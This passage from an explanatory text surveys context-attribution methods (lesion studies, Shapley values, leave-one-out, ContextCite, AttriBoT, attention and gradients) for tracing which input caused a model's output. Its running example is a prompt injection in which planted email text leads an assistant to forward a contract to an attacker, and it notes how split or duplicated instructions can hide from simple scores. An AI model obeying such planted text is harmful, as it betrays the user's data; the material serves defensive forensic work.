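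Multi-perturbation Shapley analysis estimates these values from lesions of many parts at once. The 19 neurons can be lesioned in 524,288 combinations and the 51 connections in more than two quadrillion, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 random orders for the neurons and 1,000 for the connections, which required about 70,000 different combinations. Single lesions had identified input neurons −1 and −9 as the most important, but the Shapley analysis ranked neuron 0 first and gave neuron −4 a negative value. The mechanism above explains the connections' values better than neuron 0's value, because silencing neuron 0 removes both the loop and the input from neuron −4 at once.

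Fakhar and Hilgetag describe the single-lesion results as biased, which is fair if the aim is to divide credit for the network's performance. But a single lesion correctly shows what happens when one part fails in an otherwise intact network, whereas a Shapley value averages over many badly damaged networks. An investigator who removes pieces of text from a model's context has to choose between the same two measures.

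Researchers can't produce the necessary combinations of lesions in human brains. In *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (2016), Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues used data from 148 stroke patients and divided each half of the brain into eight regions. A full analysis needs scores for 256 combinations per half, but the data included only 77 patterns of damage for the left half and 72 for the right. They trained a statistical model on the data to predict the missing scores, so the Shapley values are only as reliable as those predictions.

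Artificial networks don't have this problem. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a large language model with eight alternative subnetworks, called experts, in each of its 32 layers. In one early layer, removing a single expert lowered accuracy on a set of simple tasks by 16%, while removing the other seven made no significant difference. On school math problems, removing the 70 experts with the lowest values for arithmetic reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing one expert with a high value.

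### Activity and contribution

A part's activity can be a poor guide to its contribution. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, calculated a Shapley value for each moment of a network's output instead of one for its overall performance. They began with 30 waves feeding into one artificial neuron. When the neuron added the waves, each wave's contribution was identical to the wave itself, and when it doubled the sum, each contribution doubled. When it squeezed the sum into the range from −1 to 1, as many artificial neurons do, the contributions no longer had the same shape as the waves.

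The researchers then trained a network of 36 interconnected units to continue a chaotic signal. Unit 32 made a large contribution to the output, but an observer who recorded only the units' activity would have overlooked it because it was nearly silent, with activity between −0.0003 and 0.007. Activity and contribution can differ partly because the output layer multiplies each unit's activity by a different weight. The unit with the largest weight varied little in its activity but a lot in its contribution, and the unit with the smallest weight did the opposite. The network also feeds its output back into itself, so removing even a faint signal can change everything that follows.

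### Compensation and side effects

Brains can learn while lesioned, unlike the artificial networks in these experiments, so the effect of a lesion depends on when researchers measure it. Bell and Bultitude describe a study in which researchers temporarily inactivated the superior colliculus and then stimulated the frontal eye field. They could trigger eye movements only about half the time, and the movements were unusually variable. One structure can apparently take over from the other, but not immediately.

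Temporary silencing can mislead in the other direction, by making an area seem more important than it is. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* recounts how Bence Ölveczky's group found that rats could no longer press a lever in a learned pattern after a drug silenced part of their motor cortex, but that rats given permanent lesions recovered the skill. The group found the same discrepancy in songbirds, where temporarily silencing an area called Nif disrupts song, but destroying it does so for only a day or two. Recordings showed that losing Nif disturbed the activity of HVC, another area involved in producing song, and that the song recovered as HVC's activity returned to normal. Nif's effect on the song was real, but it does not show that the song requires information from Nif.

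Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, call a brain area permissive if other areas merely need its input to function normally, and instructive if it provides information for the task. They tested the primary visual cortex in mice trained to detect faint images. Silencing it on a third of the trials made the mice much worse at the task. The researchers then silenced it throughout each daily session, and by the first full day the mice had largely recovered. When the researchers went back to a third of the trials, the impairment returned.

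If another area had adjusted to the lost input, the mice should have become resistant to further silencing. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally rely on the visual cortex but can switch to other circuits when it stays unavailable. Sustained illumination reduced firing by only 76% on average, so the remaining activity may have helped them recover. But mice also recovered substantially after the researchers destroyed their visual cortex.

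Some compensation is even faster. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (2017) describes an experiment in which inhibiting one group of cells in the hippocampus caused previously quiet cells nearby to become active in real time.

Lesions can also damage more than their target. Monkeys had trouble relearning which objects brought rewards after surgeons removed their orbitofrontal cortex by suction. Monkeys had no such trouble after injections of a toxin that kills neurons there but spares the fibers passing through. Bell and Bultitude explain that the suction caused the impairment by cutting connections to other areas.

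Neurons tend to be active in certain combinations, and stimulation may force a circuit into a combination that never occurs naturally. The response then shows what the circuit can do, which may differ from what it normally does. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* (2021) describes keeping stimulation within a circuit's natural patterns as an emerging challenge. Randi and colleagues used pulses that evoked responses about as large as those to odors, which makes the strength of the activity realistic but not necessarily its pattern across neurons. Another review, *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* (2022), warns that any manipulation can shift the whole brain into a different state, for example by changing attention. A change in behavior may then have little to do with the normal role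 of the manipulated neurons.

### A microprocessor with known workings

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a system without most of these complications. They used an accurate simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor found in early home computers. The processor has 3,510 transistors and cannot reorganize itself after damage, and engineers understand it completely. The behaviors they studied were the startup sequences of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

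They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the other 385 was necessary for only one or two of the games. By the usual logic of lesion studies, a transistor necessary only for Donkey Kong would be specialized for that game.

Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", although the causal effect is real, since the game does not start without the transistor. Each transistor helps perform some simple function, such as adding binary digits, that many programs could use. The lesion does not show what that function is or which other games would need it. A list of necessary transistors also leaves out how the processor works, which an engineer would explain as a repeating cycle that fetches an instruction from memory, decodes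 it, carries it out on stored numbers and saves the result.

Lesioning combinations of transistors would not have been enough to reveal the mechanism. Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge that a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes, not what it computes. They understood the loop in their own network only after examining the activity and wiring around it. An investigator may need only the causal effect to identify which email caused an agent to forward a contract, but explaining how the model came to obey that email also requires knowing the mechanism.

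Recordings of the processor were also of limited help. Some transistors' activity closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the examples Jonas and Kording examined was directly involved in setting that brightness. They also calculated conditional Granger causality between the average activities of five regions of the chip. The results correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But for Pitfall they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and for Donkey Kong they indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

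Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of starting a whole game. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty, because they can rarely find a behavior that uses only one of the brain's functions.

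## What happens to the output when pieces of the context are removed?

An investigator can remove any combination of parts from a context, restore the original exactly and start again, as Fakhar and Hilgetag did with their game-playing network. Redundancy causes the same problem in a context as it does in the network.

### Scoring a fixed output

The equivalent of a single lesion is the leave-one-out effect of a span:

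LOO(span) = log P(output | context) − log P(output | context without the span).

The output here is the text the model originally wrote. The investigator gives the model the shortened context followed by that same text, and reads off the probability of each of its tokens. The logarithm of the whole output's probability is the sum

log P(output | context) = Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | context, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

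where *y*ₜ is the output's token number *t*. A transformer computes every term in one pass, without writing a new reply, so there is no sampling noise. With natural logarithms, an effect of 0.69 means that removing the span halves the output's probability.

Many small changes can add up to a large total over a long output, so *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), a benchmark for tracing agents' behavior, divides the total by the number of tokens. However, averaging may hide a change in one decisive token, such as the name of a tool, among dozens that were predictable regardless.

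The score depends heavily on which tokens the investigator includes. If the output contains the attacker's address, removing the planted instruction makes that output extremely unlikely, because the model can't guess an address it has never seen. This is true even if the assistant would still have forwarded the contract to somebody else. To find out why it forwarded the contract at all, the investigator should score the call to the forwarding tool without the address.

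Earlier parts of the output also stay fixed. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reply that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If an investigator scores only the second sentence, the passage that gives the birth year may seem irrelevant, because the model can work out the age from its own first sentence. The score captures the passage's direct effect but omits the effect mediated by the first sentence. In the earlier invented figures for the email assistant, the instruction's leave-one-out effect is 0.41 if the old reasoning stays in place and 4.50 if the assistant writes new reasoning.

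The opposite score adds one span to a context that contains none of the others:

alone(span) = log P(output | the span alone) − log P(output | no spans).

Both terms keep the user's request. This score tests whether a span was sufficient, whereas the leave-one-out effect tests whether it was necessary. An intermediate option, which *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* calls incremental attribution, adds the pieces in the order they arrived and scores each by the change it makes.

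### Two copies of one instruction

Suppose messages three and five both contain the instruction to forward the contract. The probability that the assistant calls the forwarding tool is 0.90 with both copies, 0.88 with either one alone and 0.02 with neither. Removing both lowers the log-probability by ln(0.90 / 0.02), or 3.81.

| Score | Message three | Message five | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
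| Alone | 3.78 | 3.78 | 7.57 |
| Incremental | 3.78 | 0.02 | 3.81 |
| Shapley value | 1.90 | 1.90 | 3.81 |

An instruction that appeared twice in the context raised the probability of forwarding from 2% to 90%, but leave-one-out scores almost completely miss it. Scoring each copy alone detects both but counts the effect twice, and incremental attribution gives nearly all the credit to whichever copy came first. The Shapley value averages over the two possible orders and so splits the credit equally.

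Suppose instead that each message holds half of the instruction and the assistant needs both halves, so the probability is 0.02 unless both are present. As in the two-part lesion examples, the Shapley values don't change. But the leave-one-out effects rise to 3.81 and the scores for each message alone fall to zero, so you can distinguish the two attacks by computing both simple scores. This doesn't work if an attacker writes three fragments of which any two are enough. Removing one fragment changes nothing, and neither does inserting one alone, so both simple scores are zero for every fragment.

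Ordinary documents contain copies too. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied a benchmark of questions about long PDF files, in which a chart's figures often reappear in the text or summary. In 19.5% of the test questions, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the places the benchmark lists as its source. A human review suggested that the true share was 30% to 33%.

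Yuan and colleagues then took questions that four models had answered correctly with a copy in the input, and masked only the listed source. Between 76% and 94% of the answers stayed correct, compared with 20% to 53% when they masked every copy they knew of. For 41% to 56% of the answers, masking the listed source alone failed to show that the answer depended on the fact. Each model contributed only 25 to 32 answers. The researchers chose inputs that contained a copy, so these rates describe how the test performs when copies exist. One of the four models was GPT-6.1 Sol, so the problem isn't confined to small or old models.

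If a model learned a fact in training, deleting the sentence that states it may have no effect, because changing the context doesn't remove what the model already knows. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tries to separate knowledge gained in training from knowledge taken from the context. It sets negative leave-one-out effects to zero, divides each remaining effect by their sum, and attributes a span's content to the context if its share is at least 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of spans. However, the shares don't reflect the overall size of the effects. If only one span has a positive effect, its share is 1 whether that effect is 0.001 or 5.

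### Deleting, masking and replacing

Deleting a span can change the meaning of the text around it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Here "He" refers to Charlie, but if the middle sentence is deleted, "He" refers to John.

Deletion also moves all the later text to earlier positions, and the text on either side of the cut may split into different tokens. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids both problems by leaving the tokens in place and preventing the model from attending to them. The block has to apply to every later position in the context as well as to the output, because otherwise other tokens can carry the hidden span's content forward. Even a complete block leaves a gap in the position numbers of the visible tokens, and such gaps may have been rare or absent in training.

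A third option is to replace the span with something else, such as a mask or other tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to fill in masked tokens, for which the mask represents missing information. Models trained only to predict the next token have no equivalent, so padding or a vector of zeros is an unfamiliar input to them. *ICE* (2026), a method for testing explanations of model behavior, avoids masks for these models because masks produce degenerate outputs. It uses deletion and, separately, replacement with tokens from other examples, after filtering out words that would give away the answer. Replacement keeps the length constant, but the borrowed words may still contain clues.

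Two methods are useful because each does its own kind of damage, and an investigator could mistake the effect of that damage for the importance of the missing text. A control helps to measure the damage. When Yuan and colleagues masked randomly chosen lines covering the same area as the evidence, 3.7% to 10.1% of the answers changed. If removing a suspicious span had an effect of that size, it would be weak evidence that the span caused the behavior. For a planted instruction, the best replacement is probably a harmless instruction of the same length, since it preserves the grammar and the position of the surrounding text.

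### ContextCite

ContextCite tests combinations of spans without trying all of them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues usually split the context into sentences and proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random mask, a list of zeros and ones that keeps or deletes each sentence with equal probability.
2. Compute the probability *p* that the model gives to the original output, or to one statement in it, after the deletions.
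3. Convert this to a logit, ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)], which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat for, say, 32 masks.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the logit from the mask, and use its weights as the sentences' scores.

The formula is

predicted logit = *b* + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ,

where *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if not, *w*ᵢ is its weight and *b* is a constant. The fitting method, LASSO, minimizes the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. The penalty pushes most weights to zero. As *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains, this makes it possible to use fewer masks than there are sentences, because a model typically relies on only a few of them.

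Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the assumption that each statement depends on only a few sentences by counting the sentences whose removal at least doubled or halved the statement's probability. 95% of statements had at most 11 such sentences in a summarization task and at most 6 in a question-answering task. In theory, the number of masks needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 masks were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences with temperature figures received weights of 58.1 and 33.9, and the next highest weight was 3.06.

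The logit is 2.20 with both copies of the planted instruction, 1.99 with only one and −3.89 with neither. Without the penalty, the best linear fit gives each copy a weight of 3.04, so ContextCite finds both. The fit is poor, though, since it predicts a 64% chance of forwarding with one copy when the true figure is 88%. ContextCite's ability to find the copies also depends on there being few of them. If ten messages contained the instruction and any one was sufficient, a random mask would remove all ten only once in 1,024 draws. A set of 32 masks would have about a 3% chance of including a mask that removes all ten, and without one the instruction would appear to have hardly any effect.

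Yuan and colleagues observed a milder version of this when they ran ContextCite with 128 masks on their documents. When the needed fact had a copy, passages listed as its source scored about a third as high as they did when there was no copy, and their average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together scored about as much as a single source normally would, which indicates that the credit had been split among them.

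Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate attribution methods with two measures. The top-*k* log-probability drop removes the *k* highest-scoring sentences together:

drop = log P(output | context) − log P(output | context without the top *k*).

A larger drop means the method found more important text. For *k* = 1, no method can beat leave-one-out, which computes the drop directly. In the email example, a method that correctly ranks the two copies first gets a drop of only 0.02 for *k* = 1, but 3.81 for *k* = 2.

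The linear datamodeling score tests predictions about random deletions. The evaluator draws several new masks, adds up the scores of the sentences that remain under each one, and calculates the rank correlation between these sums and the output's actual probabilities. A score of 1 means the sums rank the masks in the same order as the probabilities do. The measure suits ContextCite, which learns from random masks of the same kind.

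In tests on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, ContextCite with 32 masks matched or outperformed leave-one-out and methods based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. The main tests used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, small models from 2024. The linear datamodeling scores were lower when the spans were single words, perhaps because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

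The same paper contains an early test of tracing on prompt injection. It gives a summary figure of more than 95% for how often ContextCite ranked the planted text first, but two of the three sets of attacks fell short of that:

| Model and attack | Size of test | Planted text ranked first | Ranked in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, handwritten instructions | 20 cases | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, optimized strings | 22 cases | 85% | 85% |
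| Llama-3-8B, optimized strings | 91 successful attacks | 98.8% | 100% |

The attacks were unsubtle and mostly produced obvious changes in the output, such as a refusal to summarize an article. ContextCite did worse when the change was small. In one case, an instruction told the model to mention 10-ball, a form of pool, in an answer about a player. The model added this false detail to an otherwise normal answer, and ContextCite didn't rank the instruction first.

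ContextCite was arguably right in another case counted as a miss. The researchers had planted a string in an article about a town in New York, and Phi-3-mini refused to summarize it. ContextCite gave the highest score to one of the article's own sentences, about a protester who had burned himself to death. The model still refused when the researchers removed the string, so the string had not caused the refusal.

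### Making removal affordable

Computing exact leave-one-out scores for a context with 1,000 spans takes 1,001 passes. If each span has 100 tokens, the model must process about 100 million tokens to explain one output. Doubling the length of the context roughly quadruples that number, since there are twice as many passes and each is twice as long.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts, one of which is to store the model's intermediate results. A transformer's computation for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so removing span 500 doesn't change the results for spans 1 to 499. Reusing those results should halve the work, and in practice it made the calculation about 1.6 times faster, with no loss of accuracy beyond rounding errors.

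A hierarchical search first measures the effect of removing whole paragraphs, then tests the sentences in only the paragraphs with the largest effects. With ten paragraphs, an investigator might keep two and test their sentences in a context containing only those two. The search relies on a paragraph's effect being close to the sum of its sentences' effects. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between paragraph effects and these sums for Llama 3.1 70B on a question-answering dataset.

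The remaining reduction in computation comes from using a proxy model, a smaller model from the same family as the one under investigation. The large model writes the output, and the proxy scores that output with each span removed from the context. Sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter proxy had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and even a 1-billion-parameter proxy reached 0.88. An investigator can also shortlist spans with the proxy and rescore them with the large model. The 8-billion-parameter proxy's ten highest-scoring spans included 85% of those with exceptionally large effects on the 70-billion-parameter model.

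Together, these shortcuts made the calculation more than 300 times faster, so attribution took about a thirtieth as long as generating the response. At similar accuracy, AttriBoT was also much faster than ContextCite, but Liu and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with the large model's exact leave-one-out scores, which ContextCite does not try to reproduce.

Because of that definition, AttriBoT also has leave-one-out's weakness. If two paragraphs contain the same instruction, removing either one has little effect, and the hierarchical search may discard both before it tests any sentences. If the search keeps only one, removing that copy from the shortened context will show its full effect, so the result depends on where the cutoff falls. The proxy results come from question answering, where related models are likely to use the same evidence. But models differ widely in how readily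 they follow planted instructions, so a proxy may be less reliable for tracing an attack.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of model evaluations in a different way. It gives each span a continuous variable *w* that runs from 0 (present) to 1 (masked). Every attention head multiplies the contribution of the span's tokens by 1 − *w*, then rescales the attention weights to add up to one. The output's score is then a smooth function of all these variables, and its derivatives at zero predict the effect of masking one span.

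A single calculation gives the exact first derivative for every span. The higher derivatives are too numerous to compute, so Liaw and colleagues estimate the ones they need by turning all the dials at once in random directions. They remove a span outright if its estimate looks too uncertain. For an error of *ε*, the method needs on the order of

√(log(1/*ε*)) / *ε*

evaluations, however many spans there are. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better with the same kind of access to the model. Each evaluation costs more than an ordinary pass because it includes the derivatives.

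The guarantee holds only if the higher derivatives shrink fast enough, a condition called stability. A small test with Llama-3.2-1B was consistent with stability. The context had 12 passages, one of which contained the answer, and the estimated size of the derivatives fell over the four orders the researchers examined. They removed the passage with the answer directly and used the method for the other 11. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that with only 12 passages, computing the exact scores may be faster. Nobody has yet shown that stability holds for a large model with a long context, where the saving would matter.

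### Effects that belong to combinations

No list with one score per span can fully describe the two copies of the instruction. With *a* and *b* equal to 1 when messages three and five are present and 0 when they are not, the exact formula is

log P(forward) = −3.91 + 3.78*a* + 3.78*b* − 3.76*ab*.

The last term is the interaction, which is negative because the copies are redundant. If the assistant needs both halves of a split instruction, the formula becomes −3.91 + 3.81*ab*, and neither message has an effect on its own.

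Finding such terms is hard because 100 spans have 4,950 pairs and far more combinations of three or more. *SPEX* (2025) uses the fact that only a few combinations usually matter, and can handle about 1,000 inputs, but it still needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reached the same accuracy with about a tenth as many runs. It records the output under random masks, trains a set of small decision trees to predict the output from the mask, and converts the trees into a formula like the one above. About 200 terms were enough. The trees work well because important combinations tend to contain smaller combinations that are also important.

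Across four datasets, ProxySPEX's predictions of the model's output under new masks were about 15% to 25% more accurate than those of a LASSO fit like ContextCite's. As Butler and colleagues added masks, ProxySPEX kept improving after the linear fit had stopped. But it requires thousands of runs for a context of about 100 sentences, where ContextCite might use 32.

Exact Shapley values are practical only for small sets of documents, according to *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026). *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for crediting the sources behind AI search results, makes Shapley values easy to compute by changing how a set of sources is valued. A language model divides the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. The value of a set is the weighted sum, across the points, of the highest rating any source in the set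 received. Two identical sources share the credit equally.

But these ratings measure which sources support a statement, not which sources caused it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution. A document that didn't affect the output can get credit because it agrees with the answer. A planted instruction might get none even if it caused the model's behavior, since an order to forward a contract doesn't support any statement.

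Another way to handle redundant text is to find the copies first and remove them together. Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact in the passage under test, search the document for other passages that might state it and check each candidate. In three models, masking every passage the checker accepted reduced the share of answers that stayed correct from 76–86% to 32–38%. This was 78% of the reduction from masking all the copies the researchers had identified themselves. Masking every passage that contained a matching phrase or number worked at least as well, but it masked three times as much of the document and changed more answers that didn't depend on a copy.

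Removing all the copies shows that the output depended on the repeated content, but not which copy the model used. If messages three and five are interchangeable, each removal would have the same result whether the assistant relied on message three, message five or both, so an investigator has to look inside the model to find out.

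## Do attention weights and gradients show which text mattered?

If messages three and five contain the same instruction, a researcher might use attention weights or gradients to find out which copy the assistant used. Neither directly shows what removing a copy would do, but both take much less computation than removing spans one at a time. The model already computes attention weights as it runs. Gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in each input, need only one extra backward pass through the model.

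### A small weight on a large vector

The matrix *W* in the earlier formula for an attention head combines two matrices. The first turns each token's residual stream into a value vector, and the second, the output projection, transforms the weighted sum of those vectors. Suppose the assistant is about to name a tool, and one head attends to only two tokens:

| | "Hi" in a greeting | "forward" in message three |
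|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value vector after the output projection | (1, 0) | (0, 20) |
| What the head adds to the residual stream | (0.9, 0) | (0, 2) |

"Forward" gets a ninth as much attention as "Hi" but adds a vector more than twice as long. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2, where tokens that get little attention can have much larger value vectors. A different output projection could have shrunk the vector for "forward" to almost nothing.

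Which word affects the forwarding tool's score also depends on later layers. With the same attention weights, only "forward" affects the score if those layers use just the second number, and only "Hi" does if they use just the first.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed multiplying each attention weight by the length of the token's transformed vector. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, also take direction into account. They define the contribution of token *j* as

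*c*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ × (‖*v*ⱼ‖ / ‖*o*‖) × cos(*o*, *v*ⱼ),

where *a*ⱼ is the attention weight, *v*ⱼ is the value vector after the output projection, *o* is the total output and ‖ ‖ means length. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contributions add up to one. In the example, "Hi" contributes 0.17 and "forward" 0.83.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared these measures by using each one to rank tokens in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then set the top tokens' value vectors to zero in every layer and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text. Raw attention weights were the worst guide to which tokens mattered. Including length helped, and including direction helped most. Even the best measure describes only what a token adds to one layer's output, not what later layers do with it.

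Attention can also look the same when behavior differs. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. When the model was otherwise very likely to use the word, its mention in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention if the model used the word anyway and 1.2% if the model avoided it. "Do not" received 0.6% either way. These figures average over all heads, so they could hide a difference in a few.

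### Sinks and gathering points

Language models tend to give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. A head's weights have to add up to one, so it must attend to something even when no token is relevant. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token has unusually small value vectors, so attending to it adds little to the head's output. It attracts attention because of the direction of its key, the vector that a head compares with the current position to set the weight. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that sinks keep models from mixing too much information between tokens.

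A map of attention weights will therefore often highlight the start of the prompt, which can't hold any information about message three. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that no other token ever updates the first one, because tokens receive information only from earlier positions.

Yet sinks affect the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value vectors tend to point away from those of other tokens. Gradually shrinking the first token's value vectors in Llama-3.1-8B made the model's predictions steadily worse. They suggest that many small weights on irrelevant tokens add up to a drift in one direction, which the sink partly cancels. Removing a sink can therefore change the output even if the sink contains nothing relevant to the task.

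Later tokens can collect information from the text before them. For example, an early layer might copy the planted instruction's content to the period at its end, and a later layer might then copy it from the period to the output position. The later layer's attention map would highlight the period. Summing attention over each sentence fixes this if the content stayed within its sentence, but not if it moved to the next message or into the assistant's reasoning.

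### The 2019 dispute

The best-known argument about attention as an explanation concerned recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information forward. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied networks that read each text in both directions and then weighted the words with a single attention layer.

Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out effects. For movie reviews, attention's rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out effects, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For newsgroup posts, all of attention's correlations were below 0.15. On most datasets, gradients and leave-one-out effects agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, attention's correlation with gradients rose to about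 0.65 for movie reviews. Jain and Wallace suspected that the correlations were lower in recurrent networks because each position's vector can contain information from the whole text, which is the gathering problem again.

Jain and Wallace then shuffled the weights among the words and found that predictions often barely changed. For each text, they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged, and they often found them. In one negative review, the network's attention was on "waste", but moving it to "was" gave essentially the same prediction. They concluded that highlighting the attended words can be misleading. An exception was medical notes that the network classified as showing diabetes, where a few words were decisive and changing the attention did change the prediction.

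Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to how Jain and Wallace altered the weights. A network learns to compute its attention weights while learning everything else, whereas Jain and Wallace inserted new weights separately for each text. The network's own weights can be meaningful even if other weights lead to the same prediction.

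In one of four tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave every word equal weight, which hardly affected accuracy on newsgroup posts or news articles. They dropped both datasets because, in their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". In another test, they trained eight networks from different random starting points to see how much attention varies without any manipulation. Attention was stable for short movie-review sentences but varied widely for notes without a diabetes diagnosis, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those notes less surprising.

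For the third test, they inserted the recurrent network's attention weights into a simpler model that processed each word separately. For the fourth, they trained complete networks to match the original's predictions while attending to different words, then inserted those networks' attention weights into the simpler model. The table shows the simpler model's F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1.

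| Weights in the simpler model | Diabetes | Anemia | Short movie reviews | Long movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights clearly contain information about which words are useful for the task, but a word that helps a second model isn't necessarily one the first model relied on. The networks trained to attend differently also matched the original's predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter warn against treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction. They distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, which sound reasonable but may not describe what the model did. Tracing requires a faithful explanation,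 so the most relevant evidence is the weak correlation between attention weights and leave-one-out effects, which neither side disputes.

Later work on transformers supports this. Raw attention weights did worst in Cunningham and Muça Cirone's tests. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports two equally focused attention heads in a model for tables, only one of which had much effect when ablated. But attention weights contain a usable signal, as AT2 showed by learning which heads to rely on.

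### Following influence back through the layers

Attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), addresses the gathering problem by combining attention across layers. The usual version averages the heads in each layer, then averages the result with the identity matrix, which represents the information each token keeps. It then multiplies the layers' matrices together.

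Suppose the period puts 0.8 of its attention on "forward" in layer 1, and the output position puts 0.9 of its attention on the period in layer 2. The mixing halves these weights to 0.4 and 0.45. If the output position never attends to "forward" directly, rollout gives the word a score of 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18.

Rollout uses only attention weights, so it leaves out value vectors and feedforward networks. It also gives the same scores for every possible output, a limitation that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image classifiers. Rollout therefore can't explain why the assistant chose the forwarding tool over another.

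Gradient-times-input does depend on the output, because it multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. For the function *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, the derivative with respect to *x*₁ is 3 × 4 = 12, so the score of *x*₁ is 2 × 12 = 24. The other two inputs also score 24. These scores are correct in the sense that setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24. For a token, the inputs are the numbers in its vector, and the method adds up their scores to get the token's score.

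A derivative describes only small changes, however. If an output equals its input but is capped at 1, the derivative at an input of 3 is zero, even though removing the input would lower the output from 1 to 0. The method can also miss repeated text. In the earlier formula for two copies of the planted instruction, the derivative for either copy is 3.78 − 3.76 = 0.02, the same as its leave-one-out effect.

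Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output's score and divides it among the inputs, one layer at a time, so that the total stays the same. If a unit adds 6 from one input and 4 from another, the inputs receive 60% and 40% of its relevance. Attention also multiplies quantities together, and AttnLRP, a version for transformers, splits the relevance equally between the two factors. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show that the result can then depend on the order of multiplication:

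| Order of calculation | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The answer and every input's leave-one-out effect are 24 in both cases. You et al. confirmed the problem using two small image classifiers that computed the same function in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two classifiers had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other and almost none with leave-one-out effects.

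They also suspected a problem with how AttnLRP handles softmax, the function that turns a head's raw scores into attention weights. AttnLRP approximates softmax with a straight line, which can be badly wrong when removing a token changes the weights a lot. An older version, CP-LRP, avoids this approximation by treating the attention weights as fixed and passing all the relevance to the value vectors. You and colleagues compared the two methods on BERT, a 2018 transformer, using short and long movie reviews. They also tested rollout and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one.

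| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, short | Correlation with leave-one-out, long | Separation, short | Separation, long |
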